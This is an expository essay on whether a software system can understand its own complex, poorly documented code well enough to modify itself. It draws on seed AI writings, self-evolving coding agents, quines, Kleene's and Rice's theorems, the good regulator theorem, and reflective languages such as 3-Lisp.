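# Can a software system understand its own complex, poorly documented code well enough to modify itself?

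## What the question asks and what would count as understanding

Self-modification is a lasting change that a software system makes to the code or learned parameters that determine its later behaviour. Programmers have known how to write self-altering programs for about as long as digital computers have existed, but most uses have been modest. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to evade detection software while keeping the same underlying algorithm. Agents built on language models have made more ambitious self-modification practical, because a coding agent can read, edit and test source files, including its own. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) surveys several years of systems that turn experience from one task into lasting changes to themselves.

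A system that modifies itself needs a way to choose among possible changes. It can try them out and keep what works, or it can first consult a self-model, meaning a representation of its own structure or behaviour. The question is whether a self-model can be good enough to guide that choice when the codebase (the source files, configuration and build scripts from which developers build the system) is large, tangled and badly documented.

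### What the codebase of an AI system includes

For an AI system the codebase has to take in more than the files that programmers wrote. It has three layers.

The scaffold is the ordinary code around a language model: prompts, tools, memory and the control logic that determines the next step. Some papers call it the harness. It is written in programming language and plain English, and a system with access to its own files can read all of it as text.

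Weights are the numbers in a neural network that are set by training rather than by a programmer. A scaffold's base model is the trained network that it calls. A system may be able to open the file of weights, but it will find billions of numbers with no comments or statements, so it cannot read them the way it reads code.

The remaining layer is the code that trains and serves the model, made up of programs that prepare data, adjust the weights and run the finished network on hardware. This code is also text, but it often sits on the developer's machines, where the running agent cannot reach it. Editing the training code changes only the next model to be trained, not the present one. Writing in 2026 on the dynamics of AI systems that improve AI systems, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes an AI that takes its own files as input and improves them from one that builds an entirely new system.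 Editing a scaffold is an example of the first, while editing training code mostly falls under the second, where the system has to use its self-model to predict the behaviour of something that does not exist yet.

Zhou and colleagues divide an agent a little differently. They write its configuration at round *t* as a triple, (S, H, θ), where S is assets such as memory, skills and tools, H is the architecture that organises the work, and θ is the model's parameters, or weights. S and H together make up the scaffold. Their scheme doesn't cover training and serving code, but it adds a useful ordering by depth. A change to control flow or to the weights can influence more decisions than a change to a stored note, and is harder to attribute or reverse.

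Reading the entire scaffold still doesn't cover the other software that translates and runs it. A forum post, *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, points to existing tools that let a program change how its compiler translates it and how the Linux kernel runs it. The tools work on older code whose programmers never planned for them.

### Possession, description and causal knowledge

Suppose a scaffold cuts the output of every tool to 10,000 characters before the base model sees it. The system has the file that contains this limit, and if a user asks what the file does, the base model will probably explain correctly that it keeps long outputs from filling the available space. Having the file and explaining its purpose don't show that the system can predict what would happen if the limit were raised to 50,000.

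The model might then receive the error messages at the end of long logs, which it had been missing. The conversation history might also fill up sooner, so the component that condenses old history would run more often and could discard the user's original instructions. A system that could work out both consequences before making the edit would have an operational causal model of this part of itself, meaning a model accurate enough to choose code changes by their predicted effects on behaviour.

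*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2002) describes such differences of degree by grading the tie between a model and the thing it models as sensory, predictive, decisive or manipulative. Its example is an imaginary AI that models its own rules of thumb. At the sensory level, the AI detects that a rule is in use. At the predictive level, it forms expectations based on where the rule tends to come into play and with what results. At the decisive level, which is the minimum for an operational causal model, it can choose between actions by their consequences. At the manipulative level, it can start from a desired result and reason backward to the action, for instance by giving spare computing power to a subprocess that it has found to yield useful thoughts.

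A system can describe code fluently without meeting any of these standards. Yudkowsky repeats an old complaint against AI programs with suggestively named parts, which is that a token spelled "hamburger" gives a program no knowledge of hamburgers. A language model's account of its own scaffold has more content than that, since it usually reflects the actual file. But the model has also learned from a great deal of other people's code, so it can describe what a function with that name and structure normally does. If the local code does something different, the description may be fluent but wrong.

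### Three standards of "well enough"

How good the model must be depends on what the system must predict before it edits. The least demanding standard is to predict whether a change will achieve its aim. In the example, the aim is for the agent to stop missing errors at the end of long logs. The prediction concerns one intended effect, which the system can check afterwards by looking in one place.

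A harder standard is to predict what else the change will break. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Programmers usually look for regressions with a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the code and compare its behaviour with the expected results. A test suite can detect regressions only after the change is made, and only in behaviour that some test exercises, whereas a causal model would have to predict them beforehand.

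Precision and recall measure how well a system does this. Precision is the share of predicted items that occur, and recall is the share of occurring items that the system predicted. Suppose a system predicts that an edit will break eight functions. Six of them break, and so do six others that it did not name. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/12, or 0.5. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. In self-modification, a false alarm wastes effort or leads the system to reject a good change, whereas a missed regression stays in the code, possibly in the part that would make the next edit.

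The most demanding standard is a guarantee that a stated property survives the change, for example that the agent never runs a destructive command without the user's approval. A finite number of trials cannot establish this, because the property must hold for every input and every sequence of events. It requires proof, and computability theory shows that no general procedure can decide such questions for all programs. A guarantee also covers only the stated property. An edit could provably preserve the approval rule and still fail to help with long logs, or break the component that condenses history.

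### What complexity and poor documentation take away

Complexity makes effects harder to trace. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could in principle affect each other. In a well-organised program, a reader can rule out nearly all of these pairs by checking the interfaces between parts, but in a tangled one the reader can't. Some couplings do not appear in any list of which file calls which, such as when two components write to the same temporary file, or a parser depends on the exact wording of a prompt stored elsewhere. The limit of 10,000 characters and the component that condenses history interact only through the length of the conversation, and the code for each may never refer to the other.

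Poor documentation leaves out the code's purpose and the reasons behind it. The code sets the limit at 10,000 but includes no reason for the figure. A programmer may have chosen it because an outside service rejected longer requests, or to save money, or without much thought. The code would be the same in each case, but the range of safe changes to the limit would differ. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the people who built a program hold the essential knowledge of it.

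Not knowing what code was for also makes regressions harder to predict, because purpose determines which differences in behaviour count as failures. If an edit makes a component return results in a new order, for example, somebody may have relied on the old order, or it may have been an accident. Without a record of purpose, a system could trace every effect of the edit and still not know whether it broke anything.

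### Seed AI

The demand that a machine understand its own code before rewriting it comes largely from Yudkowsky's writings around 2000. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list message from November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. His correspondent had already asked how anyone would make a program "understand" and what the word meant, and Yudkowsky replied with a link to a design document.

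As part of his answer, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *What is a codic cortex?* a sense for code, modeled on the visual cortex, that would notice a program's low-level features, then its mid-level and high-level ones. He did not expect self-understanding to come early. The first goals in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) are for the AI's parts to work in isolation and then to produce together one thought whose every step the designers have arranged beforehand.

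The 2002 paper defines a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that makes it better at improving itself. The paper also divides the understanding of code into stages. At the lowest stage, an AI transforms code without affecting the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does, which Yudkowsky says is not real understanding. At the next stage, it grasps simple design purposes, so it knows what a stack built as a linked list has in common with one built as an array. He thought this was beyond the AI of 2002, but language-model coding agents now do it routinely. At a further stage, the AI can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to the specific algorithm responsible. At the final stage, it can trace an unbroken connection from an idea of what intelligence is, through its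 view of its own thinking, to source code and stored data. The last two stages require an operational causal model, because the AI must know how particular code contributes to the performance of the whole system. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that reaches these stages could invent new algorithms for itself, though not necessarily good ones.

The requirement circulates mostly in a later wording. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Seed AI*, such a system must understand "the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own programming". A competent reader can get the syntax from the code itself, but complexity obscures the architecture, and missing documentation leaves the purpose unexplained. The entry's reason for the requirement is that the system has to remain stable under modification and keep its original goals. That is a guarantee about a stated property, the most demanding of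 the standards above. Steve Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems (2007) has a longer list, in which a self-improving system has models of its program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons with.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky argues that access to its source code gives a machine an advantage over a brain. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they cannot observe how they form a memory or direct their attention. A program can be able to inspect its own workings, and computers are good at recording execution step by step and copying structures without loss. Human programmers also have no sense organ for code, and Yudkowsky suggests that a mind with one might surpass them at programming with fairly primitive general intelligence. Yampolskiy lists the same advantages, including that source code, unlike DNA, is quick to edit.

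Yudkowsky qualifies this in two ways. The strengths of ordinary programs will not necessarily carry over to a real AI, whose relevant complexity lies at a much higher level of organisation. A weak AI will also at first understand only small parts of itself, where programmers supply clear measures of success. He thinks a weak intelligence has this difficulty with any complex system, and that understanding itself is no easier.

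In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik doubts that an AI's ability to read its own source code would change much. He notes that human engineers already understand the source code of present-day AIs, which are simpler and less intelligent than the engineers. It should be easier to improve a system far below one's own level than one at the same level, so progress should, if anything, be faster before AIs take over the work.

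Tomasik sets this against a common mathematical argument. If human engineers of constant ability build AI, its intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c. If AIs build themselves, the rate is proportional to the level already reached, dI/dt = kI, and growth is exponential. Tomasik questions this proportionality because systems might become "fiendishly complicated", so that even small improvements take a long time. He points to commercial software, where start-ups can out-innovate large companies partly because they carry less legacy code, and where radical changes are harder in big systems than in small ones. He grants that an AI could set up virtual start-ups to try bolder designs, but it would still have to move the old system over to them. His website, Reducing Suffering (2014), also has a chart of forecasters' views on how suddenly AI will advance, plotted against their years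 of work on commercial software. He warns that the sample is not random and that the comparison does not prove which side is right.

On a third view, improvement needs selection and can largely do without understanding. Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson insist a system that programs itself must proceed by experiment, because proving each change correct in advance is intractable. Natural selection is the extreme case, which Yudkowsky describes as design-and-test with zero intelligence. Mutation is random, the test applies to the whole organism, and nothing in the process represents what a gene is for, yet it produced the human brain. Yudkowsky nevertheless treats natural selection as evidence against this view, because it almost never finds two changes that are harmful separately but helpful together, while human designers routinely plan such changes.

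Zhou and colleagues describe self-evolving agents by a rule that allows an agent to select changes to itself without a model of itself. An update mechanism proposes a new configuration based on past actions and feedback. The agent adopts it if it passes whatever check is in place, and otherwise keeps the old one. No one has to know why a candidate passed, and agents that edit agent code can work this way. However, the check must measure the right thing, and Zhou and colleagues note that a passing test covers only selected behaviour. To show that the agent itself has improved, they ask for a comparison of the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one, under matched conditions and on tasks not used to produce the update.

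## How a program can hold a description of itself, and what it cannot predict

An old objection holds that no machine can contain a complete model of itself. A complete model of a machine M must cover every part of M, including the model, so the model must contain a model of itself, which must contain another, without end. M would then have to be infinite, and so could not be a machine. Case, in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, draws this regress as a column of models within models before answering the objection. Yampolskiy lists a version of the objection among the possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement. He argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none to record the result, and that any memory it adds must be modeled too.

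If the objection were sound, no system could have a complete model of itself, even if its code were short, tidy and well documented. The objection is weak because it depends on the assumption that a description must contain a finished copy of everything it describes.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code exactly. The obvious way to write one leads to the regress. A program that prints "hello" consists of a print instruction and quoted text. To print all of itself, the program would need quoted text that contains both the print instruction and itself, so the text would have to be longer than itself.

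The solution is to quote the program with a gap in it and to use the quotation twice. In the programming language Python, one can begin with an outline of two lines. The first line gives the name `t` to some quoted text, and the second prints `t` after filling the gap in it with a quoted copy of `t`. The quoted text then has to be this same outline, with the gap at the place where the quoted text goes:

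```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

Inside the quotation marks, `%r` is the gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. On the second line, `t % t` fills the gap in the text `t` with `t` itself, in quotation marks. The result is `t = `, the quoted text, a line break and `print(t % t)`, which matches the whole program character for character.

The program's stored text has a gap where a copy of itself would go, and the program makes the copy only when it runs. The general plan in Minea's *The Recursion Theorem* (2019) is a table that describes part of the program, and code that prints the table and the rest of the program. The mathematician John von Neumann, who began studying in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce itself, used a similar division. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes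 his design as a working automaton plus a tape that holds a description of the automaton.

A program can do more with its own source than print it. The next one stores its complete source under the name `me` and then counts the characters:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

It prints 67, the length of these three lines including the two line breaks. A programmer could replace the last line with a search for a function, or with code that proposes an edit, as long as the text in `t` changes to match. If only the last line changes, the program still runs, but `me` holds the source of the previous version. A program that edits itself can therefore end up with an outdated description of itself without any error message.

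### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that the same construction works for every task a computer can perform. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states the result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For any Turing machine A, there is a Turing machine R that on any input *w* does what A does on the pair (⟨R⟩, *w*), where ⟨R⟩ is the description of R. A can perform any computable task that takes a program and some further input, such as "count the functions in this program", and R performs that task on itself. The theorem also holds for general-purpose programming languages.

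The proof follows the quine closely. Let F be a machine that takes the description of any machine M and writes out a new machine. On input *w*, the new machine first runs M on M's own description and calls the output *r*, then runs A on (*r*, *w*). Let R be the machine that F writes when given its own description. In this case M is F, so R begins by running F on F's description, which outputs ⟨R⟩ by the definition of R. So *r* = ⟨R⟩, and R then runs A on (⟨R⟩, *w*), as the theorem requires. F corresponds to the text with a gap, and running F on its own description corresponds to `t % t`.

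Holding a description of itself adds little to a program's running time. According to Case, in any natural programming system, the self-describing program runs in time proportional to the length of the task program plus the task's running time.

Fenner also derives a variant, due to Hartley Rogers, in which every computable function *f* has a program R that behaves as *f*(R) does. An automatic rule for rewriting programs is such a function, so no rule can change the behaviour of every program. For example, a rule that adds a final line to print "done" has no effect on a program that never reaches its last line. A self-modifying system with a fixed method of rewriting will therefore leave the behaviour of some programs unchanged, though it may change their speed.

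An AI agent can open its own source files, so it rarely needs a quine (a program that outputs its own source without reading it). Case illustrates this with a transparent-fronted robot that faces a mirror and copies its own mechanism onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, which avoids an infinite regress. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source inside a virtual machine, but they caution that this does not show that current language models contain such a mechanism. They add that the system would need a description of a bare language model's weights and of the machinery that runs them to modify the model completely, although it would not need a literal copy of every weight.

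The regress does return if a program runs its own description on the same input. Fenner sets his students the case of a machine R whose only instruction is to run R on the input it has received. It never finishes, because each run starts another. He also gives a machine that computes *n* factorial by running itself on *n* − 1 and multiplying the result by *n*. This one stops, since each nested run has a smaller number to deal with and the run for zero returns 1 at once. (Reflective programming has a related construction, the reflective tower, in which each interpreter has another interpreter running it.)

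### Source code and running state

Yampolskiy's point about memory is correct for a system's running state, which is everything in its memory at a given moment, including the conversation history, variable values and the current position in the code. Source code is much smaller and stays the same while the program runs. A codebase of 200,000 lines at 40 characters a line is about 8 megabytes. The machine running it may have 16 gigabytes of memory, 2,000 times as much.

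Suppose a machine has *n* bits of memory and a program reserves *k* of them, fewer than *n*, for a copy of the machine's whole current state. An uncompressed copy takes *n* bits, so it would fill the memory and leave no room for the program. Compression cannot solve this for every state. The memory can be in 2^*n* states, but the reserved bits can take only 2^*k* values, so some states must share a description. Particular states can still have short descriptions. The state of a deterministic program follows from its source, the inputs it has received and the number of steps it has taken, but to recover the state from that record, the system would have to rerun the program from the beginning.

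*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation? (2022)* applies the argument to the whole universe. A computer that simulated the universe exactly "from within" would have to simulate itself simulating the universe, and so on. The paper contrasts this with simulation "from without", where the computer's internal state is decoupled from the thing it simulates. An agent can do roughly the second by running a copy of its code in a separate process. It also doesn't need to model the memory that holds the model. To predict what happens when the limit on tool output rises from 10,000 characters to 50,000, it needs the source code and a few facts about the state, such as the usual length of a conversation.

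A program that has a complete copy of its source code does not necessarily understand it. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain operates, and suggests that the intelligence a system needs to understand itself may grow exponentially with the system's complexity. If so, a system that fully understood itself could lose that understanding by improving. He offers this as a possibility, without measurements to support it, but Kleene's theorem does not rule it out.

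Case separates a low-level self-model, such as a wiring diagram or program text, from higher-level ones that describe how the machine tends to behave. His example of a higher-level statement is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function". He regards the low-level model as more basic because a machine may be able to prove such a statement from that model and a mathematical theory. An operational causal model consists mostly of higher-level statements, and computability theory limits which of these a general method can derive.

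### A program that defeats its predictor

Consider programs that print either "yes" or "no". Suppose that somebody offers a predictor P, which takes the source of any such program and an input, and always gives the correct output in advance. By Kleene's theorem there is a program D that contains P and works as follows:

1. Obtain the source of D.
2. Run P on that source and the current input.
3. If P's answer is "yes", print "no". If it is "no", print "yes".

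Whichever answer P gives, D prints the other, so P is wrong about D. If P never answers, D prints nothing, and P has still failed to predict what D does. So no predictor gives a correct answer for every program. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could solve it, another program D could run H on D's own code, then loop forever if H answered that D stops, and stop at once if H answered that D runs forever. H would be wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem in general, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

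Case describes the argument as a two-move game in which one player puts forward a predictor, H, and the other replies with a program, D, designed against it. Because the predictor comes first, the argument shows only that each predictor fails on some program. No single program defeats every predictor, since anyone who knows what H answers about D also knows what D will do.

A system that predicts the effects of an edit is usually in a better position than P, because it has no reason to act against its own predictions. Its predictions are also conditional. If it predicts that a higher limit would make the agent discard the user's instructions, and so leaves the limit alone, the prediction is still correct. It is harder for the system to predict its own decision. Yampolskiy writes that an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first", and predicting the decision would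 often take the same work as making it.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to program behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, if a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a simple search can determine whether a program contains the word "delete", but no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever deletes a file.

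*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives the theorem from Kleene's. If a procedure Q could decide the property, we could take one program that has the property and one that lacks it, and write a program R that runs Q on R's own source. If the answer is that R has the property, R then behaves like the program that lacks it. Otherwise, R behaves like the program that has it. Q is therefore wrong about R.

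The theorem applies to the rule that an agent never runs a destructive command without the user's approval. It also implies that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether a new version behaves exactly like the old one. Zhang and colleagues similarly prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification to their self-improving programs is an improvement.

Fenner shows that optimisation has a similar limit, because no procedure can take any program and return the shortest program with the same behaviour. If one existed, it could produce an endless list of shortest programs. A program R could then search the list for a program longer than R and run it. R would behave exactly like that program while being shorter, so the listed program could not have been the shortest. Fenner notes that the same argument rules out a procedure that always returns an equivalent program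 no longer than the square of the minimum length. A self-modifying system can shorten much of its code, but it cannot have a general method for telling when no further shortening is possible.

### How fast a prediction can be

These results assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program confined to *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*n* states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2^*n* steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. So halting is decidable for real machines in principle, but with just 1,000 bits of memory this check could take about 10^301 steps, and a self-modifying system needs to predict what its code will do before the code does it.

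The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time. The proof adds a time limit to the diagonal argument. Suppose a predictor could state what any program prints within a deadline of T steps, and always needed only a small fraction of T, such as 1,000 steps for a deadline of 1,000,000. A program D could run the predictor on its own source and print the opposite of the prediction. Self-description adds relatively few steps, as Case's result shows, so D might need 10,000 steps in total. It would finish long before the deadline and prove the predictor wrong.

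A predictor that is right about every program must therefore take about as long on some programs as running them would. How close the two times must be depends on the kind of machine. For multitape Turing machines, the usual form of the time hierarchy theorem requires the longer time limit to exceed the shorter by more than a logarithmic factor.

Particular programs can still have excellent shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs a million additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 almost at once. Yampolskiy suggests that a self-improving system may be computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. That may be true of some systems or parts of them, but the time hierarchy theorem does not prove it for any particular system.

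### Answers for particular programs

All of these limits apply to methods that must give a definite, correct answer for every program. A practical analyser can also answer "unknown". A program designed to defeat the analyser can then stop or run forever without making that answer wrong. An analyser that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong but would be useless, so the practical measure of an analyser is how often it gives a definite answer about the code at hand. Many tools that list the parts an edit could affect allow some error in one direction by conservatively including parts that the edit will not affect.

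How often an analyser must answer "unknown" depends heavily on how the code is organised. Suppose every command an agent runs passes through one function, which asks for approval before anything destructive. An analyser can verify the approval rule by checking that function and confirming that no other code bypasses it. If commands can start from 40 places, and some are built as text while the program runs, the analyser will have to answer "unknown" far more often. Rice's theorem applies equally to both designs, so the difference comes from complexity rather than computability.

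A self-modifying system can also reject any edit it cannot analyse, an option the theorems do not take into account. It will then lose some good edits, but it doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy concedes that programs designed with a specific goal avoid the problem with Rice's theorem, but says that a different difficulty remains, because a change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as an improvement. Löb's theorem creates a further problem for a system that tries to prove its own proofs trustworthy.

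### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is often cited to show that a successful system must have a model. The paper considers a regulator that responds to events in another system, where the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. Success is measured by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when they vary less and zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy maps each state of the system to one definite action.

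The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, sometimes takes an action with one outcome and sometimes an action with another. If it shifted towards whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would vary less and their entropy would fall, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all have the same outcome, which means it can always take the same one without doing worse. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system, and conclude that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory".

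The component that cuts long tool outputs shows how little Conant and Ashby's theorem requires. Suppose each output is short or long, the component can keep or cut it, and the only bad outcome is keeping a long one. A component that cuts everything to 10,000 characters is a perfect regulator, since cutting has no effect on a short output. It also satisfies the theorem, because it assigns an action, always "cut", to each state. Yet it holds no information about which outputs are long or why length causes trouble. A component that tossed a coin for short outputs and cut all long ones would do equally well without being a "model" in the theorem's sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

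Critics have focused on this gap between the theorem and its title. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post, objects that a regulator that passed on the system's state unchanged would count as a model of the system. The post also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is so broad that it covers systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem is therefore no evidence that agents need one.

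Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment together have some set of acceptable states that they never leave once they are in it. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment that it updates consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. For example, a doorstop counts as a good regulator, and an observer can interpret it as having a single unchanging belief that the world is in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that designers must always begin by building a model. Their theorem also covers systems that regulate their own internal state, but the model an observer attributes to such a system is still a model of its environment. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think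 that a system must have a model of itself to regulate itself.

The forum post does give conditions under which a regulator must keep a substantial model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, it must receive some information early and more later, storing the early information must use scarce resources, and the later information must determine which of many possible tasks it faces. The regulator then has to store exactly what the early information implies about the probabilities of the system's possible states, since any of this may become relevant.

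A coding agent is in a similar position when it reads its own codebase before it knows which change it will have to make. It has limited room for notes, and the next request could involve almost any part of the code. The result does not strictly apply, because no real agent makes optimal decisions, but it suggests that a general self-model is more useful to a system that may have to make many unforeseen changes than to a system that repeatedly adjusts itself to improve a single fixed score.

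## Reflective programming: a self-description tied to the running program

A program can store a copy of its own source code, but the copy can go out of date, and editing it does not change the program. To guide self-modification, a description must be connected to the running program so that a change to either one changes the other. In the early 1980s, researchers began building such connections under the name "reflection", meaning a program's ability to inspect and alter its own structure and execution while it runs.

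### Smith's requirements

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith introduced reflection to programming languages with 3-Lisp, which he described in his 1982 doctoral thesis and the paper *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984). Lisp is a family of languages whose programs have the same form as the data they work on, so Lisp programs could already build and run pieces of Lisp. Smith argued that a program needs more than this to reason about itself.

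Smith set three requirements for a reflective system. First, it must contain an account of itself that makes sense of its parts and doesn't merely refer to them. Second, the account must be causally connected to the system, so that a change in either changes the other. He compares this to a magic kingdom where every cake automatically produces its recipe and every recipe its cake. Third, the system needs a vantage point far enough from its own activity to have it in focus but close enough to pick up the important details.

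Smith gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. A general self-description would be useless to him, because he needs to know what he was doing when the canoe tipped over. His conclusions must also affect how he paddles afterwards.

Debuggers, the tools programmers use to pause and examine a running program, already have a causal connection. A debugger can read and alter the stack, which records the procedures in progress and their data. This record is always accurate because the computer uses it to run the program. But the details differ between implementations, and the debugger has to avoid disturbing its own entries on the stack. Smith wanted to provide the same access cleanly, from within the language.

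### A tower of interpreters

An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions step by step. A Lisp interpreter keeps track of the expression it is working on, an environment and a continuation. The environment lists the current values of names. The continuation is the work that remains once the expression has a value. For example, while the interpreter works out `(* 2 3)` inside `(+ 11 (* 2 3))`, the continuation is to add the result to 11 and carry on.

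Lisp programmers had often written interpreters for Lisp in Lisp itself. Such an interpreter describes how Lisp runs, but it has no causal connection to the underlying interpreter that runs it. Smith notes that the Lisp-in-Lisp interpreter cannot look up a value that the underlying interpreter has given a variable.

In 3-Lisp, an interpreter at level 1, itself a 3-Lisp program, runs the user's program at level 0. A copy of this interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on without end. Each interpreter holds the state of the level below as ordinary data. A programmer can define a reflective procedure, which runs one level above the code that calls it, as if it were part of the interpreter.

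One of Smith's examples is `bound`, which determines whether a name has a value at the point where the program calls it:

```
(define BOUND
  (lambda reflect [[var] env cont]
    (if (bound-in-env var env)
        (cont '$T)
        (cont '$F))))
```

Here `env` is the environment, `cont` is the continuation, and `$T` and `$F` stand for true and false. Suppose a program gives `x` the value 3 and then calls `(bound x)`:

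1. The level-1 interpreter reaches `(bound x)` and finds that `bound` is a reflective procedure.
2. It leaves `x` as a name instead of replacing it with 3. It then runs the body of `bound` at level 1, with the name `x` and the environment and continuation of level 0 as inputs.
3. The body searches the environment and finds an entry for `x`.
4. It passes `$T` to the continuation, and the program at level 0 resumes with "true" as the value of `(bound x)`.

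An ordinary procedure could not do this, because it would receive only the number 3, not the name. Reflective procedures can also change what the program does next. Smith's `quit` never uses the continuation it receives, so the rest of the program does not run. Even `if` is a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp, so users can define basic constructs of the language themselves.

Having more than one interpreter avoids a problem that Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, call introspective overlap. If a reflective procedure ran at the same level as the code it inspects, its own execution would alter the environment and continuation it was inspecting. At level 1 it has its own environment and continuation, which the interpreter at level 2 maintains. But a reflective procedure may call another, which then runs at level 2 and relies on level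 3, so no fixed number of levels is enough for every program.

### An infinite tower on a finite machine

Jim des Rivières, who implemented 3-Lisp with Smith, explained in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1983) that nearly all levels of the tower do the same monotonous work. He calls a level boring if it processes only the standard interpreter's code. A program's degree of introspection is the smallest number *m* such that every level above *m* is boring. An ordinary program has degree 1, because only the level-1 interpreter processes user code. A program that defines and calls `bound` has degree 2, because the level-2 interpreter processes the body of `bound`.

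A conventional implementation can run any program of degree 1. To run one of degree 2, it can run a real copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter, which then runs the program. Each further degree requires one more copy. This works even if the degree isn't known in advance, because the implementation can start with no copies and restart the program with one more whenever it reaches code it can't handle. However, des Rivières warns that each layer of interpretation usually slows a program by orders of magnitude.

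He therefore proposes an implementation that moves between levels. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation constructs the state that the next interpreter up would have had if it had been running all along, and continues from there. It moves back down once the upper level is doing only routine work again. Moving down is hard to do safely for every reflective language, because user code at the upper level may have left behind a "time bomb" that takes effect later. Smith reports that 3-Lisp's interpreter can run itself without accumulating any state, and that the whole tower can be implemented in only about 50 lines.

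Wand and Friedman (1988) offer another solution in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*. In their language, Brown, only the bottom interpreter runs. The levels above exist as a stack of suspended continuations, and the system generates a further level only when a program reaches it. A user who exits the prompt at level 0 arrives at a prompt at level 1, and can keep exiting to higher levels indefinitely.

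### Objects that describe other objects

In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), Maes extended the idea beyond Lisp. She defines a reflective system as one that is about itself in a causally connected way. Her example of causal connection is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system stores a description of itself that is connected to the system in the same way.

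Most reflective languages achieve the connection by what Maes calls procedural reflection, in which the system's description of itself is also the code that runs it, so the two cannot disagree. But the same text must be both easy to reason about and efficient to run, and these requirements often conflict. The alternative is declarative reflection, in which the description consists of statements about the system, such as a limit on how long a computation may take, and the interpreter must find a way to make them true. Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build this.

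Procedural reflection gives a system an accurate self-description of its code and state, but the system would still have to derive from it the statements about behaviour that an operational causal model needs. Any edit to this self-description, good or bad, also takes effect in the running program.

Maes tested procedural reflection in 3-KRS, an object-oriented language, where an object is a bundle of data and the procedures that work on it. Every object in 3-KRS has a metaobject, which holds the code for how the object inherits properties from other objects, how the system prints it and how it creates new instances. A programmer can trace a program without changing it by temporarily attaching a metaobject that prints information before and after each step. An object can normally inherit from only one source, but Maes gave an object representing Mickey Mouse a special metaobject that lets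 it inherit from both "human" and "mouse".

A metaobject protocol turns this arrangement into a documented set of operations that programs can override. The best-known example belongs to the Common Lisp Object System (CLOS), which Demers and Malenfant in 1995 considered the most accomplished reflective system yet. *Objects, Reflection, and Open Languages* explains that a good design can confine a change to one object, one class or one computation, or apply it to the whole system. Programmers have used such facilities to add features that normally require a new language, including persistence, which lets objects outlive the program run that created them.

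### Mirrors

In most object-oriented languages with reflection, a program's ordinary objects also carry the operations for inspecting it. Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, argue for moving these operations into separate objects called mirrors. A program then examines or changes an object through its mirror. Developers can leave mirrors out of a program that doesn't need them, and a tool can use the same operations on its own process or on one running on another machine.

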